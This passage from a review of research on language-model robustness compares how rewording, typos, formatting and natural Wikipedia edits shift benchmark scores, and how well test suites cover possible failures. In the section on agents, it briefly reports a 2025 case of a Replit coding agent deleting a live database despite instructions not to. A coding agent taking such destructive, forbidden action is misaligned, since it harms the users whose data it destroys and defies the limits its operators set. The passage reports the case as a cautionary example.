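| Qwen 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

The average scores across rewordings are close to the original scores, but the highest and lowest are far apart. On average, rewording lowered GPT-4.1's SimpleQA score by less than a point, but the model failed at least one rewording of about a third of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA with the original wording and also when the researchers took its most common result for each question across the wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the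 questions.

The best case suggests that models have knowledge their usual answers don't reveal, so Faghih and colleagues tried to elicit it by telling seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of the seven got more questions right, but often gave many more wrong answers too. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. More guessing alone would produce the same pattern.

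The paper's figures for the math problems are inconsistent. GPT-4.1's worst case on GSM8K is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, with a best case of 96.5%. The difference between best and worst case must equal the share of problems with mixed results. That share is 26.5% according to the detailed disagreement rates, which matches 70.0% and rules out 87.2%. The introduction also seems to understate the disagreement. It reports conflicting results on up to 47% of questions, but the detailed figures for the smallest Qwen 3 model on GSM8K imply 65%.

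Bad rewordings can distort the worst-case score more than the mean, because a single one can make a model fail an item. On GSM8K, human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs they judged. If every disagreement reflected a faulty rewording and the faults were spread at random, a problem with eight rewordings would have a 47% chance of containing at least one. The real effect should be smaller, because faults probably cluster on certain problems and a model can still answer a slightly faulty question correctly, but it isn't negligible. When GPT-5 also had to approve each rewording, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1-mini's most common result differed from its original result fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. For weaker models such as GPT-3.5, the stricter check made almost no difference.

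The July study has no control for repeated runs because each model answered each wording only once. The October follow-up added one by having four models answer about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings each, five times per wording, with randomness switched on. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness significantly more often than repeated answers to one wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right. Worst-case accuracy was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower, and best-case accuracy 1.1 to 9.7 points higher, with one answer to each of five wordings than with five answers to a single wording.

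Changing a prompt's wording affects a model's answers, but noise can account for much of the raw disagreement between them. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen 3 8B disagreed 17.2% of the time when the wording differed and 6.6% of the time when it was the same. Without the repeated runs, a tester would have attributed all of the 17.2% to wording, although more than a third of it would have appeared anyway. Switching off randomness reduced this noise but did not remove it. When Faghih and colleagues reran identical prompts with randomness off, 0.2 to 4.9% of the results changed.

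## How much current language models change with the wording

Heavy typing errors still lower leading models' scores by several points, while a careful paraphrase often lowers them by less than one. This is the main pattern in the October 2026 revision of Brittlebench, in which Romanou and colleagues applied fifteen changes to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The changes fall into four groups, and none should affect the correct answer.

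- Word-level changes include typing errors, missing small words such as "of", and extra or missing spaces.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Added material includes a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases are new versions of the question by GPT-4o, with different words, a different sentence structure or no set rule.

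The table gives the fall in points under the most harmful change in each group, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase | Mean of the four | Mean of all fifteen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
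| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

The paper's "average" is the mean of the four largest drops in score, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B's score drops more than twice as much as GPT-5's. Across all fifteen changes, the two models' drops are close, because quotation marks and the persona caused most of Llama's.

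The typing errors are also more frequent than most people make, since the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points on such text, and only about 2 on MMLU, so ordinary typing errors would presumably lower its score very little.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. It lost 3.7 points when extra spaces were added around punctuation, while no other model in the table lost more than 1.1. Losses this similar across changes may have a cause other than the wording, such as a difference between the runs, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once. They also point out that testing GPT-5 with minimal reasoning understates what it can do. With only six benchmarks, the 95% interval for its loss under word-level changes is wide, from 4 to 17 points.

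### Whether the questions stayed the same

Romanou and colleagues checked the four changes most likely to damage a question: typing errors, missing small words, merged words, and split words. They used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 altered questions with their originals, and it flagged only five as having lost crucial information, including one where the change broke up "greater than". Three experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs in 94% of cases. The check is somewhat lenient, because the judges could use the original to work out a garbled word, while the model taking the test sees only the altered version.

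In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, 1,000 SQuAD questions and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-form answers. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each test in two ways, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by keeping the words but changing the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 points with changed grammar.

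These drops are much larger than Brittlebench's. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points to synonyms on MMLU, but only 0.8 to new vocabulary across Brittlebench's six benchmarks. The most likely reason is that Kostić and colleagues also rewrote the answer options. In their example, about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities" and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are technical terms, which the instructions had told the program to leave unchanged. The new versions might confuse a psychology student too, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the synonyms.

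On SQuAD, where the program had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, F1 fell by 3.4 points when it substituted synonyms and by 2.7 when it changed the grammar. These drops are probably a better estimate of the effect of rewording than the 7.72-point drop on MMLU.

### Changes in the rankings

In Brittlebench, a single change to the text altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This matters more to someone choosing between models than an equal fall in every model's score would. Many of the reorderings were small. If two neighbours in a ranking of six swap places, the rank correlation with the original order is 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, which is hardly more than one such swap. Line breaks around the text had a larger effect, lowering the correlation to 0.63. The study does not report how often the order would change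 if the testers repeated the original test.

Kostić and colleagues' MMLU ranking barely changed, although they call leaderboards brittle. Synonyms changed the order of only about 3 of the 253 possible pairs of models, because nearly all the stronger models lost a similar number of points. Changing the grammar on SQuAD altered the order of about 16 pairs. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD when the program substituted synonyms, but the models in those five places had started within half a point of one another on the score that apparently determined the ranking.

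The order of the answer options can have a larger effect. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) gave nine open models the same MMLU-Pro questions several times, placing every correct answer under a single letter each time. Llama 3.1 405B led Llama 3.1 70B by 1 point in one arrangement (70.5% to 69.5%) and by 12 points in another (75% to 63%). Real exams don't put every correct answer under one letter, so the test exaggerates the effect, but it shows that a model's tendency to choose certain letters can determine how two models compare.

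Nalbandyan and colleagues also varied the instructions around each question. Across nine ordinary instructions, accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points depending on the model, although the abstract gives the maximum as 10%. On MATH it varied by 2 to 7.9 points. They left out a tenth instruction, which told the model to reply with only a single letter and sharply lowered every model's score. It probably stopped the models from working through the problem, which would mean it changed the test conditions as well as the wording.

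### Twenty wordings of one problem

Thakur and colleagues measured how often a model solves a problem under every wording. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One language model wrote about 20 new versions of each problem, changing the style, the names, the setting or the order of the information. A second discarded versions whose answer it judged to have changed, and a third graded the results. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered each version once.

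Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 38.2% under every wording and 99.2% under at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the worst and best cases were 74.7 points apart on average.

The 38.2% does not mean that Phi-4 usually fails reworded problems. If it had a 93.4% chance of solving each version of every problem, with independent errors, its worst case over the original and 20 rewordings would be even lower:

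worst-case accuracy = 0.934²¹ = 24%

In one passage, Thakur and colleagues put the number of rewordings at roughly 13. Counting the original wording, that would make the baseline 0.934¹⁴ = 38%, the same as Phi-4's result. Real problems differ in difficulty, so neither figure is a fair baseline for Phi-4.

Some of the failures may also come from flaws in the rewordings. The most harmful kind of rewording breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions, and it made the models lose 48.9% of their correct answers. In the paper's example, a problem about the thickness of four books, the original states that the third book is 5 mm thinner than the second. The part of the new version that the paper prints has a question about how much thinner it is instead, and gives no measurements. Phi-4's answer was that there wasn't enough information, which is correct if the rest of the new version also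 lacks the measurements.

Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the rewordings or the grading. When they used other language models to write, check and grade the test, the average share of problems lost to rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. They describe this difference as within the confidence intervals, but those intervals are only about 4 points either way. So about a quarter of the measured loss depended on the choice of models.

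The eight models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording reduced performance the most. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fragility depends on the kind of rewording rather than on the model. However, the models would also agree if some kinds of rewording often removed information.

### Whether fragility fades as models improve

Thakur and colleagues also claim that the best models on a benchmark are the ones whose scores depend most on the wording. Their evidence is that strong models lose many more problems to rewording than they gain, while weak models gain about as many as they lose, or more. The difference between losses and gains has a correlation of 0.98 with the score on the original wording. Much of that correlation follows from the definitions:

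losses − gains = (original − worst) − (best − original) = 2 × original − best − worst

Both quantities being compared include the original score. A model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93. If a set of models answered at random with different success rates, then with enough wordings each would have a worst case near 0% and a best case near 100%. Each model's losses minus gains would be close to 2 × original − 100%, so the correlation with the original score would be almost perfect.

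A better test is the share of its correct answers that a model loses under at least one rewording. These shares follow from the paper's own results:

| Model | GSM8K, original wording | Correct answers lost | MATH-Hard, original wording | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 60% | 61.8% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 59% | 58.8% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.6% | 68% | 49.4% | 84% |
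| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.6% | 77% | 26.0% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4% | 94% | 9.0% | 100% |

By this measure, stronger models are less fragile on both mathematics benchmarks. The pattern is weak on MMLU, where seven of the eight models lost between 71% and 79% of their correct answers. Faghih and colleagues also found stronger models less fragile on SimpleQA, where GPT-3.5 lost about 77% of its correct answers under some rewording and GPT-4.1 lost about 35%.

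The opposing view is that fragility mostly shows that a model has not yet mastered the task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness research has concentrated on hard tasks and therefore underestimates how robust models are on easy ones. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets. The easiest were IMDB, film reviews to label as positive or negative, and BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage. The hardest was GPQA, on which the models averaged 45%.

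Each item appeared in 24 set-ups, which combined two phrasings, two or four solved examples, three levels of noise in the text and two levels of randomness. On IMDB, every model was right 95 to 97% of the time, but consistency across all 24 set-ups ranged from 81% to 94%. Across all 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found similar results in ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables. Across its datasets, robustness and performance had a correlation of 0.91. They conclude that very high accuracy on a task is a good sign that a model is ready for use on it. They also expect models to become robust without special effort as more tasks become easy for them, so researchers could spend less time measuring robustness.

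Two findings support their case. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that difficulty had the same effect without any rewording. When they ran identical prompts five times with randomness on, 85% of the answers to the easiest MATH problems stayed the same, compared with 29.6% for the hardest. Thakur and colleagues found that rewording overturned 38.1% of the correct answers a model had given with low confidence, compared with 18.5% of those given with high confidence.

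But the 92.4% mostly reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets, while a buyer usually has to choose between several models for one task. Accuracy would have been a poor guide to how much GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B differed in consistency. On BoolQ, their accuracy was within a point, at about 94%, but their consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively. With 100 items, that 22-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone. On MMLU, the two models differed by 6 points in accuracy and 40 points in consistency.

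The paper's comparison with chance adds little, because it assumes the same success rate for every item. The link between accuracy and robustness can also fail for weak models. On FinQA, the set of financial questions in ToRR, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models, 4%, but the highest robustness score, because it was consistently wrong.

Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and points lost, but the smallest models had almost nothing to lose because they scored near or below 25%, the level of random guessing. As a share of the points above that level, the larger Qwen 3 and Llama models lost less than the smaller ones. Qwen 3 235B lost 9.4 of 60.5 points, or 16%, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 lost 9.7 of 41.0, or 24%. The Llama 70B model lost 17% and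 the 8B model 21%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose fewer points even without this adjustment.

Not every study finds that stronger models are steadier. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ran 12 models under 26 configurations of the testing software. On average, another equally defensible configuration could turn 85% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones, and a model's sensitivity did not correspond to its leaderboard rank. Most of the evidence still suggests that models become steadier on tasks they master, but it does not support dropping robustness tests once accuracy is high.

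### Replies that the scoring program misreads

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 instructions per benchmark that varied in tone, in whether the options had letters or numbers, and in the form of the reply. For the four open models, they scored the three multiple-choice benchmarks in two ways. One compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, much as in the MMLU example at the start. In the other, the model writes a reply and Gemini 2.0 Flash judges whether it matches the correct answer.

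The scoring method made a large difference. Under the probability method, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the 12 instructions. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when the judge replaced the probability method. Hua and colleagues give Gemma's range under the judge as 17 points, which must be a mistake, since 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

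The wording of the instructions may explain this. One instruction asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". A model that follows it will give "I" a high probability as the next word, so the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to the answer it would have written. However, the two scoring methods differ in more than how strictly they match answers, because only one lets the model write an answer. On MATH, where both methods used written answers and the ordinary scoring program could recognise different forms of the same expression, the rankings were equally stable under either method.

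*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this explanation. Across 140,000 replies from four models, differences in accuracy between prompt formats depended strongly on whether the program could extract an answer from the reply.

Some of Brittlebench's largest score drops are probably also partly due to incorrectly formatted answers. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the unaltered questions and 10.7% when quotation marks surrounded the text. Random guessing would get roughly 20 to 25% on tests like these, so 10.7% suggests that many replies had no answer inside the special tags that the scoring program requires.

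Qwen 3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of small coding tasks, fell from 37.2% to 0.9% under word-level changes. The model often copied the broken words into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r", which cannot run. This failure would matter to a programmer, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understood the task.

Better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 instructions. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, whether the answer was right depended on the instruction. Overall accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out. The researchers take the other 73% of questions, where the result was the same every time, as evidence that instructions have minimal effect.

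### Why the studies disagree

Five of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and depending on the study, it looks very steady or very fragile.

| Study | Change | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 12 instructions, ARC-Challenge, language model as judge | mean accuracy 82.6%, standard deviation 1.0 point |
| Romanou and colleagues | paraphrased questions, six benchmarks | accuracy up 1.8 to 3.2 points |
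| Romanou and colleagues | quotation marks around the text, six benchmarks | accuracy down 21.6 points |
| Kostić and colleagues | synonyms in questions and options, MMLU | accuracy down 8.1 points |
| Nalbandyan and colleagues | none: five random runs of one prompt, MMLU-Pro | accuracy varied by 2.3 points, 38% of answers the same in all runs |
| Thakur and colleagues | all rewordings of each problem, GSM8K | 82.6% in the original wording, 18.8% under every wording |

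The largest differences between rows come from the measure used. The first four rows give average accuracy, while in the last, a problem counts as failed after one wrong answer in about 20 attempts. Difficulty also matters, since MMLU-Pro has harder questions than ARC-Challenge and up to ten options, so the model's answers there varied a great deal even when the prompt stayed the same. The results for quotation marks probably include many replies that the program could not read.

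A user who asks a question once, in clear language, can expect roughly the published accuracy, perhaps a few points less. If customers word each question in a dozen different ways, at least one wording will likely get a wrong answer for a sizeable minority of questions, and for half or more if the questions are very hard for the model.

### Reasoning and the newest models

Step-by-step reasoning protected Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly against typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces, although it lets a model first work out what a garbled question means. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21% without reasoning and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it, so reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 percentage points. These falls are about half the average for the same three changes in the main results. This analysis left out questions where the program could not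 extract an answer, so the smaller falls are another sign that unreadable replies added to the main figures.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Reasoning made GPT-4.1 much steadier when nonsense preceded the question. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a misleading detail to economics exam problems lowered scores by about 12 points, whether or not a model reasoned by default. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at what a robot did and score how well it followed an instruction. When the wording of the instruction changed, reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less steady.

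No published test appears to measure how rewording affects the accuracy of models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The closest is *AlienBench* (2026), in which models invent an alien creature and are scored on its novelty. Under six wordings of the request, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.80 and 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Claude scored higher under four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. However, each score is based on only about ten replies, and the wordings were not quite equivalent. In one, the creature "evolved" on its planet, which could reasonably lead to a different creature.

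*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) covers slightly older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It presents the same logical problem in formal terms and as a question about biology. Claude Sonnet 5 found the right solution in 92% of cases with the formal version, but in only 8% with the biological version and a general request to formalise it first. This is much more than a change of wording, since the model has to recognise the logical structure behind the biology. The result is still relevant to ordinary use because people bring problems to a model in the language of their own field.

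Scores can change even when the wording doesn't, and anyone who runs the missing tests will have to allow for this. *GardenBench* (2026) gave a group of models the same tasks every day from July 20 to July 28, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 outscored it a few days earlier and again the next day. If a tester had run the original questions on one day and the reworded ones on another, the difference in scores could have come entirely from the date.

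## How much of the possible failure the suites cover

A model can pass every test in a suite and still fail on something the suite leaves out. A suite can be broad or narrow in the text transformations it applies, the tasks and languages it includes, the range of behaviour it brings out in a model, and how closely it matches real use. Gui and colleagues write that TextFlint's transformations "cover all aspects of text transformations", but even if that were true, it would describe only the first of these kinds of coverage.

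### Tasks and languages

TextFlint and ExplainaBoard each have 12 tasks. The table compares them with HELM, the test collection Liang and colleagues built for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*.

| Suite | Tasks | Languages | Test material | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFlint (2021) | 12 | English, Chinese | 24 datasets | 95 |
| ExplainaBoard (2021) | 12 | 40 | 50 datasets | 400 |
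| HELM (2022) | 6 in its core | English | 42 scenarios | 30 |

Coverage is very uneven across tasks and languages. Liu and colleagues had 74 systems for named entity recognition and 64 for splitting Chinese text into words, but only 6 for natural language inference and 3 for detecting what a request is about. Their list of tasks adds up to 45 datasets and 361 systems, which is less than the totals they give. The 40 languages probably come mostly from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark that the website also hosts, so any one task may cover fewer. In TextFlint's detailed results, Chinese appears in only one task.

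HELM differs from the other two because Liang and colleagues measured coverage directly. They first listed what they wanted to test and then counted how much of it they had tested. Each scenario on the list combines a task, a type of text and a language. For the 16 core scenarios they wanted seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency:

coverage = combinations measured / combinations on the list = 98 / 112 = 87.5%

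The rise in the average model's coverage of the core scenarios, from 17.9% to 96.0%, is a figure of the same kind.

These percentages depend on what the list includes. HELM's core is entirely in English, and if the list had also included every scenario in a second language, the same results would have given 48% instead of 96%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge leaving out, among other things, question answering in neglected English dialects and measures of trustworthiness. The counts for TextFlint and ExplainaBoard cover only what they contain, so they don't show how much is missing.

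TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. But its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when Liang and colleagues counted the worst result across several altered versions of each item.

### Kinds of input change

Later suites contain both more and fewer changes than TextFlint.

| Suite | Changes to the input | How the researchers chose them |
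|---|---|---|
| TextFlint (2021) | 20 universal, 60 task-specific | levels of language, plus known weaknesses of each task |
| NL-Augmenter (2021) | 117 | contributions from many researchers |
| FLUKE (2025) | 17 | levels of language from spelling to dialect, plus known biases |
| Brittlebench (2026) | 15 | the part of the prompt that changes |

Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) offered co-authorship of *NL-Augmenter* to anyone who contributed working code. They hoped that people from different backgrounds would think of variations that a single team would miss. The collection includes Yoda-style word order, speech hesitations and look-alike letters, as well as 23 filters that select parts of a dataset. But the contributions were spread unevenly across levels of language. Of the 92 labelled by level, 44 changed words, 6 changed characters and 3 changed sentence structure.

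The most common type of change did less harm than some rarer types. Thirty transformations that changed words lowered a natural language inference model's accuracy by an average of 4.4 points, while two that changed word forms lowered it by an average of 28.5. Dhole and colleagues also report an average fall of 31 points for character changes, but that figure comes from a single transformation. They tested fewer than half of the 117 transformations, so the averages for the smaller groups are rough.

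They also found that the task a transformation was designed for poorly predicted which models it would hurt. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) therefore applied the same 17 changes to every task. GPT-4o wrote the altered texts, and people checked them and updated the correct answers. The table shows slightly weighted changes in score, which are close to percentage points.

| Task | Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
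|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting contradictions in a dialogue | negation | −18.5 | −23.7 | −29.6 |
| | capital letters | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | spelling | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Named entities | negation | −4.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| | capital letters | −0.5 | −3.8 | −6.4 |

Each figure is based on about 100 items, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The effect of negation on dialogue is far too large to be chance, and a tester who tried only changes to spelling and capitalization would have missed it. These results support the conclusion of Otmakhova and colleagues that a handful of familiar tests can fail to reveal a weakness.

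Romanou and colleagues compare Brittlebench with eleven earlier works, including TextFlint, in a table with a column for each of five kinds of change. They credit TextFlint with word-level changes, paraphrases and task-specific changes, but not with changes to the instructions or to other parts of the prompt. This is fair, because TextFlint's creators designed it for models that worked without prompts. Only Brittlebench has a tick in all five columns, but its creators chose the columns. The table has no column for languages, dialects or changes that reverse the correct answer, and it omits CheckList, NL-Augmenter and FLUKE. Brittlebench uses only changes that keep the correct answer the same, so it doesn't test changes like turning "tasty burgers" into "terrible burgers", the kind that lowered performance most in TextFlint's main results.

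### Why a count of transformations says little

Several transformations can expose the same weakness. NL-Augmenter has two transformations that lengthen place names, another that lengthens names in general, and at least five that deal with abbreviations. A model that can't cope with long names might fail three tests because of that one fault. If another researcher contributed ten more ways to lengthen a name, the number of transformations would rise to 127, but the suite would reveal hardly any new weaknesses.

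TextFlint's count of 6,903 altered test sets also overstates the variety of its changes. Even if all 80 of its transformations suited all 24 datasets, applying each one once would make only 1,920 sets. Most of the sets must therefore be combinations or repeated versions of the same changes. Combining changes can make a test harder, but adding synonyms to items with changed numbers barely did.

Two changes that produce similar scores aren't necessarily redundant. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six kinds of change, including typing errors and shuffled words, in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 models. Two changes could affect the generated text to a similar degree while disrupting different parts of the model, so a developer who fixed one problem would have no reason to assume the other was fixed too.

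### Measuring coverage of behaviour

Software engineers can check how much of a program's code their tests run. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, adapted this idea to language models. A neuron is one of the many small units whose values a model calculates as it processes a text. The researchers divided each neuron's range of values into bins and counted how many bins the tests reached:

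neuron coverage = bins reached by at least one test / all bins

Their refined version counts only the neurons linked to words and word pairs that matter for the task. They generated CheckList tests for BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, and discarded each test that didn't add enough coverage. This removed about 63% of the tests.

Sekhon and colleagues report that the failure rate on the remaining tests was higher by an average of 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa. These gains use the best of ten thresholds for how much coverage a test had to add, picked separately for each type of test. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa. Discarding tests at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so the method may have done little better than random discarding. It also had no clear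 advantage for choosing extra training examples. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, BERT scored 90.41% with examples chosen for coverage and 90.45% with random ones.

Tests can reach new bins without revealing faults and can miss faults in bins they have already reached. Neuron coverage also requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

The same study contains more useful evidence on whether passing one CheckList test predicts passing another. These are the failure rates before the researchers discarded any tests:

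| Sentiment test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| Place names changed | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| Negated criticism, such as "not bad" | 10.4% | 95.4% |
| Opinion given as a question answered "yes" | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Opinion given as a question answered "no" | 85.2% | 57.5% |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on typing errors and place names but failed nearly every test of negated criticism. A developer could not have predicted that failure from the first two results. They also could not have used BERT's results to decide which tests to run on RoBERTa, even though the two models are closely related.

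*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) fine-tuned models on some CheckList tests and measured their performance on others. In one case, a model learned to pass a reading test it had not seen, as long as its training included other tests from the same group. But models that improved on the tests they were trained on sometimes got worse at the rest. Tests within a group therefore overlap to some extent, but passing the tests in one group is only weak evidence that a model will pass those in another.

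Nobody can test a behaviour they haven't thought of. For example, *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) lists requirements for sentiment analysis, including that changing a person's name or a place shouldn't affect the verdict. The list has no such rule for the names of organisations, although they shouldn't affect the verdict either.

### Artificial and natural changes

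Most robustness tests use a program to change the inputs, but users need a model that copes with the changes people make. In a 2020 study of 204 image classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to new photographs. The large drop that Miller and colleagues found on Amazon reviews came from a change of source, which typing errors and synonyms don't imitate.

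Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, looked for natural changes in Wikipedia's edit history. Many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia, so they could replace a passage with a later version of the same paragraph. They kept the questions and gold labels, and dropped any question whose answer no longer appeared in the text.

On SQuAD, such edits lowered the F1 of 16 older fine-tuned models, including several versions of BERT, by at most 1.5% of the starting value. Thirteen open language models with up to 14 billion parameters had larger drops on other tests. Their average relative drop was 3.9% on BoolQ, 8.6% on the English part of TyDi QA, and 22.2% on DROP, where questions often require counting or arithmetic.

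The result on DROP may be partly due to invalid items. If an editor corrects a number in a passage, the right answer to a calculation can change even though the old answer still appears in the text. When people checked 210 SQuAD items on which an edit had caused an error, they judged 86% valid, but Wu and colleagues report no such check for DROP. They tested GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, only on SQuAD questions chosen because edits had made older models fail. Its accuracy on one such set fell from 93.2% to 85.9%.

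Where an edit fell in the passage mattered more than its purpose. Edits that improved a passage could cause errors, and vandalism sometimes helped the models. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the items that models began to get wrong after an edit, compared with 71.5% of those they kept getting right. A suite that alters words at random will often leave that sentence unchanged, so it may understate the effect of editing it.

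Training experiments give some evidence that artificial and natural changes are related. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on passages with natural edits, its relative performance drop on the hardest edited passages shrank from 15.2% to 11.2%. Training on artificial changes to characters and words also helped older models handle natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. Earlier work on machine translation had not found this benefit.

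But these experiments show that artificial changes can be useful for training, not that a good score on them predicts a good score on natural ones. Testing that would require applying both kinds of change to the same questions and checking, across many models, whether those that stay accurate under one also stay accurate under the other. Wu and colleagues leave this to future research, and apparently nobody has published such a comparison for the models of 2026. Until someone does, we can't assume that a good result on typing errors carries over to natural changes.

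### Long answers, conversations and agents

Transformations work because the tester knows the correct answer to the altered item. But a request for a ten-page report has many good answers, so the tester has no single correct answer to compare the model's report with. ExplainaBoard covers summaries and translations by comparing them with reference texts, but this becomes less useful as the number of acceptable answers grows. Testers can instead score answers against a list of criteria or have a language model judge them, but then they have to check the judging too.

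Live conversations are also hard to test. FLUKE includes dialogues, but the model only has to say whether the last line of a finished dialogue contradicts what came before. In a live conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply, and one misunderstanding may change the rest of the conversation, so a tester can't rely on a script altered in advance.

Agents can also do damage. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A test that scores only final answers would not record the deletion if the answer was correct.

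Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability tests for this kind of work. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web searches and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had survived an error check. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency compares five runs of each task. It covers whether the agent succeeds, which steps it takes, and how much time and money it uses.
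- Robustness compares accuracy before and after three kinds of change: paraphrased instructions, altered data formats, and tool failures with a fixed probability of 20%.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its success.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does.

For each kind of change, robustness is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it

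Most models scored close to 1 for tool failures and altered formats, but their scores varied much more for paraphrases. This is surprising, since a failed tool seems a more serious obstacle than a reworded request. The overall robustness figure obscures some of this variation because it averages the three ratios. For example, if an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% under paraphrases and stays the same under the other changes, its ratios are 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.97.

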